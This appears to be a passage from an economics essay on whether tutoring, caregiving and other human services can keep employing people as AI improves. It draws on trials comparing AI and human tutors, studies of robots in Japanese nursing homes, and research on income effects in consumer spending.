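Imas opens his essay on scarcity with Starbucks, which spent years cutting staff and automating its coffee shops to protect its margins. In Lichtenberg's retelling (*The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, 2026), chief executive Brian Niccol then reversed course, and the company began hiring more baristas and rolling back automation. It also brought in handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats. Imas takes this as a sign that customers valued the human details more than efficiency. He stresses that baristas aren't artists or performers, and that people like dealing with other people.

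The case is interesting because Starbucks sells a standardised product and had its own money at stake. But it changed several things at once, including the seating, so any gain may not come from human service. More baristas also make drinks faster, which would please even customers who never speak to them. To isolate the human premium, the company would have to compare shops with the same seats, prices and waiting times, some with a person at the counter and some without. Starbucks also hasn't turned against AI, and told Lichtenberg's magazine, *Fortune*, that it expands the use of AI where it helps staff and drops it where it doesn't.

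### Survival is not a growing share

An occupation can survive, and even grow, while its share of the economy shrinks. If total pay in an occupation rises by 1 per cent a year and the economy grows by 3 per cent, the occupation's share falls by more than 60 per cent in fifty years. A surviving occupation can also be small, like the 67,500 travel agents on Ozimek's list of survivors.

Human services would have to start with about two fifths of all spending to rule out a transformation in the long run, even if buyers found everything else a poor substitute. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1 per cent. It could grow, but it has stayed small through more than a century of recorded music and film, and Trammell thinks new goods have repeatedly drawn spending elsewhere.

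Waiters come closer to supporting the objection, because there are so many of them and their number has grown so much. But no machine can yet do their whole job, so their growth can't show what diners would choose if one could. Musicians have faced a cheap and excellent alternative for generations. Their occupation has survived, but its share of the workforce has probably fallen. None of these cases has both a machine that does the whole job and a rising share of spending on the people who used to do it.

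## Can tutoring remain work for people?

Human and machine work can be compared more directly in tutoring than in music or restaurant work, because several research teams have given some pupils a human tutor and others a machine, then tested them all. A tutor explains the material, works out why a pupil got something wrong and sets suitable practice. For these tasks, pupils and parents mostly want the pupil to learn, whether a person or a machine does the teaching.

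A good tutor also motivates pupils, checks that they have done the work and cares whether they succeed. Even if a parent doesn't mind what gets a child to practise, the child may practise for a person and ignore a program. Some families also value a tutor's care for its own sake.

### What human tutors achieve

*The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) combined the results of 89 randomised trials of tutoring for children up to the end of secondary school, published between 1985 and 2019. The average gain was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* equates this to about four extra months of learning for a typical primary school pupil. The effect is large for education, but far short of the two standard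 deviations that Benjamin Bloom made famous in 1984.

Some programmes worked much better than others. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, an earlier version of the same analysis, found larger gains when tutors were teachers or classroom assistants rather than parents or other non-professionals, and when sessions took place during the school day. Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, a review of the research, add that the best programmes hold at least three sessions a week, keep groups very small, follow the school curriculum and give each pupil the same tutor throughout. Having the same tutor could help because the pupil may not want to disappoint them. It could also help because the tutor knows the pupil's weak spots, which software can record too.

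Schools find these conditions hard to maintain as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, analysed 265 trials and found that the effects in those most like a large American programme were a third to a half as big as the often-cited average. So the human tutoring that most schools could buy is much less effective than that average.

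### Can AI explain as well as a person?

In 2025, Google and the British company Eedi ran a small trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. When pupils made a mistake in maths, some chatted by text with an expert tutor and others with Google's LearnLM, whose messages an expert checked and could rewrite. Pupils in both groups nearly always corrected the mistake. On new problems in later topics, pupils with the supervised AI succeeded 66.2 per cent of the time and pupils with a human tutor 60.7 per cent (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*).

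A larger trial did not repeat that lead. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) describes how 1,179 pupils in ten UK schools used Eedi's platform for one lesson a week over ten weeks, with a teacher in the room. After a wrong answer, pupils received the platform's standard written help, a text chat with an expert human or a chat with one of two versions of an AI tutor. Pupils who chatted with a human or an AI got 56 to 58 per cent of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43 per cent for those who got the standard help.

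But neither kind of tutoring raised scores on Star Maths, a broad standardised test. The 916 pupils who took it both before and after did about as well with the AI as with the standard help, and slightly worse with a human tutor. Eedi thinks the tutored pupils covered less material in more depth. The sessions also took only about half an hour a week, and pupils got tutoring only after making mistakes. Ten weeks may have been too short to show a gain. In an earlier trial of its platform without AI chat, Eedi found no clear effect after six months but a gain of around 0.3 standard deviations after two years.

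*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without human supervision on 2,383 adults, mostly of university age. Participants took practice versions of the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam, before and after an hour spent with a human tutor on a video call, with one of 13 AI tutors in a typed chat, or watching unrelated videos. The AI groups gained 6 percentage points more than the video group, or one or two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.6 points less than people with human tutors, with a margin of error from 2.2 points less to 1.0 point more.

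AI and human tutors were more closely matched in maths than in verbal reasoning, where the researchers could not establish that the two were equivalent. They also didn't test how much people remembered later, and nobody in the study worked through practice questions without a tutor, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports on a study of another AI tool, which struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback.

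AI can also help the tutor instead of the pupil. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a human tutor might say next during an online session. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating, according to *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator. If AI made an inexperienced tutor nearly as good as an expert, schools could hire from a much larger pool of people, and a shortage of subject experts would no longer limit how much tutoring they could offer.

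Good AI tutors have roughly matched expert humans at explaining, diagnosing mistakes and setting practice, over periods from an hour to ten weeks. These trials provide much less evidence about motivation. The British human tutors could only type, so pupils never saw or heard them, and the GRE participants were adults who had agreed to take part in a paid study.

### Getting pupils to do the work

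Many children don't use an AI tutor at all when left to themselves. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which 355 American primary school pupils were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for at least an hour a week for 14 to 31 weeks. Of those assigned to work alone, 39 per cent in one district and 47 per cent in the other never used it. Average use was 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second, though the supplier recommended at least 30.

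Other pupils in the trials had a human helper, either a member of the after-school staff or an older pupil, who encouraged them but didn't teach. The helpers added 1 minute a week in the first district and about 4 in the second. Their pupils read 71 to 80 per cent more stories on the platform, but from such a low base that their reading scores didn't improve. They were also no more likely to log on at all. Robinson told Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that pupils never came close enough to the recommended use to show whether the AI tutor worked. Sal Khan, whose Khanmigo was among the best-known AI tutors, has also acknowledged that students didn't engage with it much.

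Pupils often left educational software unused long before chatbots. The National Student Support Accelerator cites research on 181,000 pupils with access to a maths platform, of whom 5 per cent reached the recommended half hour a week and 41 per cent never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in use. This suggests that the adults around a child affect use at least as much as the software's appeal does.

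*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that supports this. The trial covered 48 maths classes with 1,763 pupils, and randomly assigned half the classes to use Google's Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced each topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion. In these classes, 69 per cent of pupils reached the target of 12 hours. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary lessons, with a wide margin of error (0.03 to 0.49). Google makes Gemini, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and paid an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

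The Sierra Leone result is close to the average for human tutoring, but the trial didn't include human tutors, and the pupils had a teacher throughout. The trial shows that one adult can get a whole class to use an AI tutor, so AI tutoring doesn't have to involve one adult for every child. However, pupils who were already good at maths gained the most, so struggling pupils may have needed more individual attention than they got.

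An Arizona school district had partial success with Goblins, a maths tutor that let pupils talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half of 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week and scored higher than similar pupils who used it less. These pupils may have been keener to begin with. Only 6 per cent used it for half an hour a week.

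Students can also use an AI tutor to avoid studying. At the University of Maryland, 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports that among 2,379 students, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The losses were larger for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

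Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite in a supervised room. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without AI. Those who had asked it for explanations kept their advantage, while the few who had it write the essay did not. AI may help people who have to spend the time studying anyway and lead others to study less, which would explain both results, but the experiments differed in too many ways to prove this.

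### Does the adult have to be a person?

Holding pupils to account seems to need someone who schedules the session, notices when a pupil stops working and can do something about it. Parents want this for its results. Software could take over some of it, such as alerting a parent when a child hasn't logged on, but it would still rely on the parent's authority.

Motivation is harder to classify. In Washington, D.C., pupils were 7 per cent less likely to be absent on days when they had tutoring. They may have wanted to see their tutor, or they or their parents may have thought those days more useful. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) found that pupils with both an AI tutor and remote human tutors improved more on standardised tests than pupils with the AI alone. That comparison wasn't randomised, and the human tutors may have provided better teaching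 as well as encouragement.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the tutor being human. Researchers could do so by sending every pupil the same encouraging messages, with half the pupils getting them from real tutors under their own names and the other half from an AI. If the pupils who heard from tutors turned up more often, they would be responding to the person as well as the words.

Such a result would blur the distinction between work that production needs and work that buyers want a person to do. A parent might care only about exam results and still have to hire a human, because the child will only work for a person. Human labour would then be a necessary input to learning, even with better AI. This would slow the growth of total output only to the extent that output still depended on what people had learned.

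Care is the part of tutoring most likely to be valued for its own sake, but it also has the least evidence. Someone preparing for the GRE probably wants little beyond a better score. The parents of a shy seven-year-old may be paying partly for an hour with a kind adult who is interested in their child. But they could also get that from a football coach, a music teacher or a grandparent, so even a strong desire for human attention doesn't necessarily create demand for tutors.

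### What tutoring costs and who buys it

Northcutt and colleagues use 75 dollars an hour as the price of an expert GRE tutor, based on one company's published rate from 2018. The Stanford brief recommends at least 90 minutes of tutoring a week for ten weeks. At 75 dollars an hour, those 15 hours would cost 1,125 dollars per pupil one-to-one, or 281 dollars in a group of four. School programmes can cost less, because many employ university students or classroom assistants.

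The cheapest AI tutor that matched the humans in *StudentBench* used about 7 cents of computing per session, so 15 sessions would cost roughly a dollar. A company would also have to pay for software and support, and schools would have to pay for devices and an adult in the room. Even so, a family choosing only on price and test results would take the AI. The family would choose the human only if it valued the human's presence at nearly 75 dollars an hour.

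Many people can tutor. Loeb and Robinson report that teachers, classroom assistants, university students and paid volunteers can all be effective, and that one recruitment campaign nearly tripled applications from students by emphasising the pay. This makes it hard for ordinary tutors to earn much more than people with similar skills in other jobs, even before workers displaced by AI start looking for tutoring jobs. It also makes tutors hard to count, because those who tutor in the evenings after another job don't appear in figures based on people's main occupation.

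Richer families buy more tutoring, and England's Department for Education calls access "deeply unequal" (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). The department plans to offer schools AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils by the end of 2027. Few of these pupils would otherwise have had a private tutor, so the plan could greatly increase the amount of tutoring in England without taking much work from human tutors.

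### Tutoring as a contest

Some families buy tutoring to get ahead of other families. Suppose 1,000 pupils compete for 100 university places, and the university ranks them by exam score. If each family buys 50 hours of tutoring and every pupil improves equally, the same 100 pupils get in. Each family still had a reason to pay, since a pupil without a tutor would have fallen behind. If every family then buys 100 hours and the pupils again improve equally, spending doubles and the same pupils still get in. The tutoring may teach pupils something useful, but families would pay for it even if it didn't.

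South Korea, where competition for the top universities is intense, shows how large this spending can become. In the government's survey for 2024, 80 per cent of schoolchildren took private lessons, at a total cost of 29.2 trillion won, a little over 1 per cent of GDP. These figures include music, art and sport as well as exam subjects. Families earning at least 8 million won a month spent 676,000 won a month per child, and families earning under 3 million spent 205,000. The richer group spent 3.3 times as much per child, but its average income was probably more than 3.3 times as high. If so, richer families spent a smaller share of their income on each child's lessons, and the income elasticity was below 1.

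If an AI tutor raises marks as much as any human can, families won't need a human tutor to compete, and will try to get ahead through longer hours of study or better software. But if a human adds even a little to what the AI can do, some families will pay a lot for it. If a place at a top university is worth 200,000 dollars to a family, and a human tutor raises the child's chance of getting in from 10 to 12 per cent, the tutor is worth 4,000 dollars, even if the child gets only one more question right. In *StudentBench*, human tutors still produced the highest average gain in the verbal section, while several AI tutors did better than humans in maths.

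A contest may not create many jobs, though. South Korea's most famous exam teachers sell video lessons to huge numbers of pupils, so they earn like Rosen's superstars and replace many ordinary tutors. Governments can also restrict tutoring, as China did in 2021 when it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects. Some parents then hired tutors illegally, which suggests the ban had not removed their reason for competing.

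### How large could tutoring become?

Pupils who have a good AI tutor and will use it no longer need a human tutor to explain material or help them practise. Many won't use it without an adult, so they still need adults to motivate and supervise them, although one adult can often do this for a whole class. Some families also pay for human contact for its own sake, and nobody has measured how much they would pay for it if the AI taught just as well.

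The table gives a generous upper estimate of tutoring's share of the economy. The assumptions are that AI takes none of the work, all of America's roughly 50 million state school pupils get one-to-one human tutoring at $75 an hour, each tutor teaches 1,000 hours a year, and GDP is $30 trillion.

| Tutoring per pupil per year | Total cost | Share of GDP | Tutors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours (90 minutes a week for 10 weeks) | $56 billion | 0.2% | 750,000 |
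| 54 hours (90 minutes a week for 36 weeks) | $203 billion | 0.7% | 2.7 million |
| 180 hours (an hour every school day) | $675 billion | 2.3% | 9 million |

Nine million tutors would be about four times the number of American waiters. But if AI did the teaching and each adult supervised 20 pupils, the same 180 hours would need only 450,000 adults, whose time would cost about 0.1 per cent of GDP.

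Economic growth would not necessarily raise these shares. If tutors' pay rises as fast as GDP per person, tutoring's share of GDP stays the same unless pupils take more hours, and children already at school all day can't take many more. If tutors' pay rises more slowly, the share falls. Adults might take up human lessons in languages or the piano, and rich families might bid up the price of the best exam tutors. Even if these two changes together doubled the largest figure in the table, tutoring would make up less than 5 per cent of GDP.

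## Can caregiving remain work for people?

Looking after children, the sick and the old employs far more people than tutoring does, and populations are ageing. A carer who spends an hour with one client can't spend the same hour with another, so care looks much like Baumol's string quartet. But carers spend part of that hour on lifting, laundry and record-keeping, which most clients don't need a person to do.

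### Jobs, pay and share of output

Home health and personal care aides help disabled, ill and older people with everyday life. They held 4.3 million American jobs in 2024 and earned a median of $34,900 a year, against $49,500 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects 847,300 more of these jobs by 2035. That is about one in seven of all the jobs it expects the economy to add. In *Childcare Workers*, however, the Bureau expects childcare jobs to fall by 3 per cent between 2024 and 2034, from 991,600. Their median pay is $15.41 an hour.

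Caregiving involves less money than you might expect from the number of jobs. The table uses *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* from CMS, the agency that runs America's main public health insurance programmes.

| American spending in 2024 | Billions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes and continuing care retirement communities | 219.9 | 0.7% |
| Home health care | 169.4 | 0.6% |
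| Other health, residential and personal care | 320.5 | 1.1% |
| Total | 709.8 | 2.4% |

The third row includes ambulances and health services in schools, so the total probably overstates spending on care of the old and disabled. It leaves out childcare. It also leaves out hospitals, which employ many nurses and cost another 1.6 trillion dollars. If every aide worked full-time at the median wage, aides' pay would come to about 0.5 per cent of GDP. The 847,300 new jobs would add 0.1 per cent of GDP at 2024 pay.

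England shows the same gap between jobs and output. Adult social care there has about 1.6 million filled posts, more than 5 per cent of all jobs. *The economic and social value of the UK adult social care sector* (Alma Economics, 2025) puts the sector's direct contribution across the whole UK at around 34 billion pounds, a little over 1 per cent of the economy. The trade press gives a higher figure for England, 77.8 billion pounds a year. Oonagh Smyth, who heads the workforce charity Skills for Care, told a UK parliamentary committee that only about 31 billion of an earlier 68.1 billion estimate was wages and profits in the sector itself. The rest came from its suppliers and from what care workers spend elsewhere.

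Official bodies expect England and Japan to need many more carers. England will need about 470,000 new posts by 2040, a 27 per cent increase, to keep up with the growing number of people over 65, according to The Care Home Environment's *New report shows adult social care's £77.8bn contribution*. In Japan, where 29 per cent of people are already 65 or older, the government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040, as Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues report in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2026).

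None of these figures shows that carers' jobs are safe from AI. The English and Japanese figures estimate what an older population would need, whether or not anyone pays for it. The American projections assume that technology will keep advancing at its past pace, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress gets much faster.

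### What people want from a carer

The Bureau lists six typical duties for aides. Five are practical: help with washing and dressing, housework, appointments, transport, and shopping and cooking. The sixth is to keep clients involved with their friends and communities. Some aides also check vital signs, give medication and keep records.

Nursing staff are fairly consistent about which of these tasks they want robots to do. Eggleston and colleagues cite a review of studies in which staff welcomed robots for heavy or background work but worried about robots that bathe residents, feed them or keep them company. Family carers surveyed in Hungary wanted robots that help people move about and call for help in an emergency, but were more hesitant about feeding and intimate care.

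Some people receiving care would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger, and feeding robots have let patients eat with less help. But washing and feeding also give a resident time with another person, which may be part of what staff want to protect. A home could in principle use a machine for the bath and have someone chat with the resident afterwards, but that person's time would have to be paid for.

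Someone other than the person receiving care often pays for it. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers 62 per cent of spending in the table's third row. A public programme can more easily check whether a resident is clean, fed and safe than whether anyone was kind to them. A daughter who pays for her father's care may worry most about falls, while he may look forward mainly to the conversation.

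Childcare tasks are harder to separate. A machine could cook lunch and write the daily report for parents, but an adult watching a toddler is usually also comforting and talking to the child. Stable relationships with carers are among the strongest predictors of how young children develop. If children develop better with a person than with any machine, even parents who care only about results will still need to hire a person. Childcare is also among the few occupations that Friis and Riley's respondents opposed automating, however good the AI.

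### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan's government began funding subsidies for nursing-home robots in 2015, which lets researchers study what happens when machines take over part of the work. The government defines a robot as any device that senses, decides and acts, so the term covers bed monitors that alert staff when a resident has got up or fallen, as well as machines for lifting people.

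Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, when 26 per cent had at least one robot. Monitoring systems were the most common, and under 3 per cent of homes had a robot for communicating with residents. Homes with robots had 3 to 8 per cent more staff than similar homes without them. But well-run homes might both buy robots and attract workers, so the researchers also estimated the effect of robots using differences between prefectures in how many the authorities planned to subsidise. Those plans seemed unrelated to local labour shortages. They estimated that robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and of nurses by 39 per cent, and made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

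The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 per cent increase means about a dozen more people, which is a lot for devices that typically received a subsidy of at most 1,000 dollars each. All of the increase was in temporary and part-time staff. The data are headcounts, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have grown.

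In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found a much smaller association in surveys of Japanese homes from 2020 and 2022. Their summary for the Cato Institute reports that doubling a home's monitoring robots is associated with 3 per cent more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. Homes with more robots also lost staff less often, restrained residents less and had fewer cases of bed sores. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports 26 per cent fewer bed sores and 3 per cent fewer full-time care workers. Robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. All of these are correlations, and they may arise because improving homes bought more robots.

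Lee and colleagues also found that as robots took over specific tasks, carers shifted their effort to "human touch" work. This shift is welcome if lifting and watching residents had left carers less time to give them attention. But in a Japanese government survey, 32 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less. Residents lose nothing when a sensor replaces a check on them while they sleep, but fewer visits mean less company for lonely residents who are awake.

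Japanese nursing homes had good reasons to keep their staff. Care employers advertise about twice as many jobs per applicant as the national average, and public homes are nearly full, so a robot that saves an hour of work there relieves a shortage. The studies can't show what a home would do if it had all the staff it wanted and a machine that could do most of their work.

### Company from a machine

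Paro is a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it. In a trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group spent 15 minutes with the seal three times a week for ten weeks, another had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and a third had ordinary care. The working robot held people's attention better than the switched-off one, and it improved mood and reduced agitation more than ordinary care did. But it was no better than the switched-off seal for mood or agitation, so having something soft to hold may explain much of the benefit.

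Chatbots can hold a conversation, which Paro can't. In 2025 a team at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist, although they knew it was a machine. The trial had no group treated by human therapists, so it can't show which works better or how much extra people would pay for a human therapist.

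People value a reply less when they know a machine wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that people who described their troubles felt more heard by AI-written replies than by human-written ones, but felt less heard when told a reply came from an AI. Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,282 people, in which an AI wrote replies that the researchers labelled as human or AI. Participants rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and they consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. Participants in both studies did not have to choose between a free chatbot and a person who charges by the hour.

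Talking to an AI companion, a chatbot that people use as a friend, can ease loneliness in the short term. De Freitas and colleagues found that it did so about as much as talking to another person. Longer use may be less helpful. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people, those who used a chatbot most ended up lonelier and socialised less, though this may be partly because lonely people use chatbots more.

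*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) argues that some caring skills will always need people. A nurse who has helped many patients through bad news draws on that experience, whereas AI learns only from records of what people said and did. In Wong's model, some tasks need both first-hand experience and general knowledge. Because AI has no first-hand experience, it can't do these tasks however cheap computing becomes. Spending then shifts towards them, and the wage for first-hand skill rises.

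The conclusion depends on Wong's assumption that records can't convey enough of the skill. The experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that they can for comforting words, since people preferred the AI's replies when they didn't know the source. The assumption may hold better for noticing from a patient's posture that something is wrong, but cameras can record posture too. People valued the replies less when they learned that an AI wrote them, which is stronger evidence for lasting human work because improving the AI wouldn't change that reaction.

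Avoiding that loss still has to be worth a carer's wage. Many people who talk to a chatbot at three in the morning would otherwise talk to nobody. AI companions can therefore provide a lot of company without reducing or increasing paid work for carers.

### Why care pays badly

Carers' pay has been rising from a low level. The median pay of American aides rose by 41.6 per cent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5 per cent for the median occupation, according to Wagedex, a website that compiles official wage data. About 96 per cent of occupations still pay more than aides earn. The Homecare Association (2026), which represents British home care companies, cites a median of £12.60 an hour for English care workers outside the public sector in December 2025, 39 pence above the legal minimum.

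Governments buy much of this care and can hold down what they pay. Japanese nursing homes can't raise their fees to attract staff because the government fixes the price of publicly insured care. In England, the Homecare Association says public bodies pay less than it costs to provide home care lawfully. Its members would benefit from higher rates, but care workers' low wages are consistent with its claim. The British government plans minimum pay standards for the sector, with the first agreement expected by 2028, according to Care England's *Pay in the adult social care sector in England*.

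When the price of care can't rise, unmet demand leads to waiting lists and rationing. Li and Hussein (2026), in *Understanding the adult social care market in England*, report that public bodies approved fewer than half of requests for state-funded care. But low pay doesn't always leave posts empty. England's adult social care vacancy rate fell in 2025/26 to its lowest in a decade, according to Care Talk's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade*.

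Families who pay for care themselves soon run out of money. A full-time American aide on median pay costs about 70 per cent of what the median worker earns before tax, and care around the clock would cost about 147,000 dollars a year in wages alone. If carers' pay rises as fast as everyone else's, economic growth doesn't solve this for a family that lives on its wages, because the aide still costs the same fraction of its income. Nurseries reduce the cost by sharing a carer among several children. At carers' 2024 median wage, one carer for four toddlers costs about 8,000 dollars a year per child before rent and food, and one carer for two toddlers would cost twice as much per child.

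Families can also provide care themselves. AARP, an American organisation for older people, estimated that relatives and friends provided 36 billion hours of unpaid care to adults in 2021, worth 600 billion dollars. That was about 2.5 per cent of GDP, roughly the same share as all the paid care in the table. Unpaid care limits what paid carers can charge, because a parent who could earn 30,000 dollars has little financial reason to pay 35,000 for childcare.

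Unpaid care also makes care's share of output a poor guide to how much care people receive. If two neighbours who each looked after their own mother unpaid swapped roles and paid each other 20,000 dollars a year, GDP would rise by 40,000 dollars, but neither mother would get any more care. If AI left people with more free time, relatives could provide more care while the paid sector shrank.

Many people can work as aides, because the job typically requires a high school diploma and a short period of training. Registered nurses also care for people in person, but they need a degree and a licence, and their median wage is $93,600. A need for human contact therefore doesn't by itself make a job badly paid. Wong's model predicts rising pay for first-hand skill partly because people can supply only a limited amount of it. The supply of aides could be less limited, especially if AI displaces millions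 of people from other work.

Finally, carers can't charge for some of what they achieve. Good childcare helps parents keep their jobs and may help children do better in school years later. An aide who notices an infection early may prevent a costly hospital admission, but the saving goes to the insurer. Families and care companies have no reason to pay for benefits they don't receive, so they buy too little skilled care from society's point of view.

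### What the statistics count as output

Statisticians struggle to measure care because nobody puts a price on its output, as Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) observes of health services. They traditionally assumed that the output of unpriced public services equalled the inputs, which in care are mostly hours of work. On that assumption, productivity can't grow, whatever happens to the clients. In 2005 a review led by the economist Tony Atkinson urged British statisticians to measure what public services achieve. They now adjust the measured output of some services for quality, but these adjustments capture only part of what matters to clients.

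Suppose a nursing home doubles its monitoring robots, hires 3 per cent more carers and keeps the same number of residents. If statisticians measure output by the hours carers work, output rises by 3 per cent and productivity is unchanged. If they measure it by the number of residents, output is unchanged and productivity falls by about 3 per cent. If they adjust for quality, and fewer bed sores and restraints make each day of care worth 5 per cent more, output rises by 5 per cent and productivity by about 2 per cent.

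Hours are sometimes the right measure, however. If a resident wants company, a carer who spends half as long with them delivers half as much. Hours are a poor measure of lifting or medication, where the resident wants only the result. Counting hours can also hide a decline in care, because an hour with a new carer every month counts the same as an hour with a familiar one. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation finds that high turnover in British care reduces output while new staff learn the job.

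These errors distort measured growth but not the share of spending, which is calculated from money paid. If statisticians missed quality improvements of 1 per cent a year in the American care in the table, they would understate GDP growth by only 0.02 percentage points. The same error across all health care, which is 18 per cent of GDP, would understate growth by 0.18 points. That is most of the 0.24-point drag that Duernecker and colleagues attribute to the changing mix of American industries since 1949, although health care was a much smaller part of the economy for most of that time. Some of the apparent Baumol effect on growth may therefore come from failing to measure improvements in care.

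### Technology, preference or money?

Current technology limits how much of the physical work of care machines can do. If robots could lift, wash and cook safely, each client would need fewer hours of human work, and care's share of spending would fall unless people bought more of other services from carers. This physical work would no longer belong to Baumol's stagnant sector, just as roofing would not if machines could do it.

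Money seems to be the main limit on how many hours of care people get. English councils turn away applicants, and families who would like more help can't afford it. If AI made governments and families richer, they could buy many more hours, and the share could rise for years even as machines took over tasks. How much governments could spend would depend on what they could still tax.

People's preference for human carers will matter most once machines can do the physical work cheaply, but the evidence on it is the weakest. People value comfort less when they know it comes from a machine, but nobody has measured how many hours of human company they would buy at a carer's full cost. The next table shows how much those hours matter. It assumes that 10 million Americans receive one-to-one care at $30 an hour, including the provider's overheads, that each carer works 2,000 hours a year, and that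 GDP is $30 trillion.

| Human care per person per week | Annual cost | Share of GDP | Carers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | $312 billion | 1.0% | 5.2 million |
| 40 hours | $624 billion | 2.1% | 10.4 million |
| 168 hours (day and night) | $2.6 trillion | 8.7% | 44 million |

Care could become much larger than tutoring because a frail person can use a carer at any hour. But the scenario in the last row would take about a quarter of all American workers and come to less than a tenth of GDP. Carers would spend much of their time watching over someone asleep, which a monitor can do. It is easier to imagine families buying 20 or 40 hours of company for its own sake. Care would then have about the same share of the economy as it has now, but carers would do very different work.

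## Do people spend a larger share on human services as they grow richer?

In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 per cent do, because machines let each farmer grow far more food. Food became cheap, and workers moved into factories and then into services. Imas expects AI to cause a similar shift, from work that machines can do to teaching, care, hospitality and other services where customers want a person to do the work.

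Food's share of spending fell both because food became cheaper relative to other things and because incomes rose. Suppose a family spends 40 of its 100 dollars on food. If the price of food halves and the family eats only a tenth more, its food bill drops to 22 dollars. If prices stay the same but the family's income doubles, it might spend 50 of its 200 dollars on food. Food's share then falls from 40 to 25 per cent, because the family doesn't want twice as much food. Cheaper food also makes the family richer, so economists need data on many households or countries to separate the two effects.

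Baumol's mechanism raises the share of spending that goes to human services only if they become more expensive relative to other things and buyers don't switch away from them. A strong income effect could raise that share even if all prices fell equally.

### Income and prices in 39 countries

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated how much each force contributed. Many earlier models gave people a fixed minimum need for food. That need becomes trivial as incomes rise, so the income effect in those models fades almost by construction. Comin and colleagues used demand functions in which budget shares can keep changing however rich people become:

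log(S/M) = (1 − σ) log(pₛ/pₘ) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) log C + constant

S is spending on services and M is spending on manufactured goods, pₛ and pₘ are their prices, and C is an index of real consumption. σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors. If ε is above 1 and σ is below 1, the share of spending that goes to services rises as consumption grows, even if prices stay constant.

They fitted these functions to surveys of American households from 1999 to 2010, surveys of Indian households from 2007 to 2012, and data on 39 countries since the Second World War. For the average American household, the income elasticity was 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. A household that doubled its total spending would therefore spend about 2.3 times as much on services and about 1.3 times as much on food at home. The Indian households spent about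 half their money on food, but the relative strength of the income effects was similar.

Comin and colleagues then calculated how far income and prices could each explain the movement of workers between sectors within countries. Prices accounted for 2 per cent of the predicted shift between farming and manufacturing, and 27 per cent of that between manufacturing and services. That leaves at least 73 per cent for income, the figure in their 2020 draft. Imas quotes "over 75%", which appears in a 2019 draft. In the published abstract, Comin and colleagues write only that income effects account for "the bulk".

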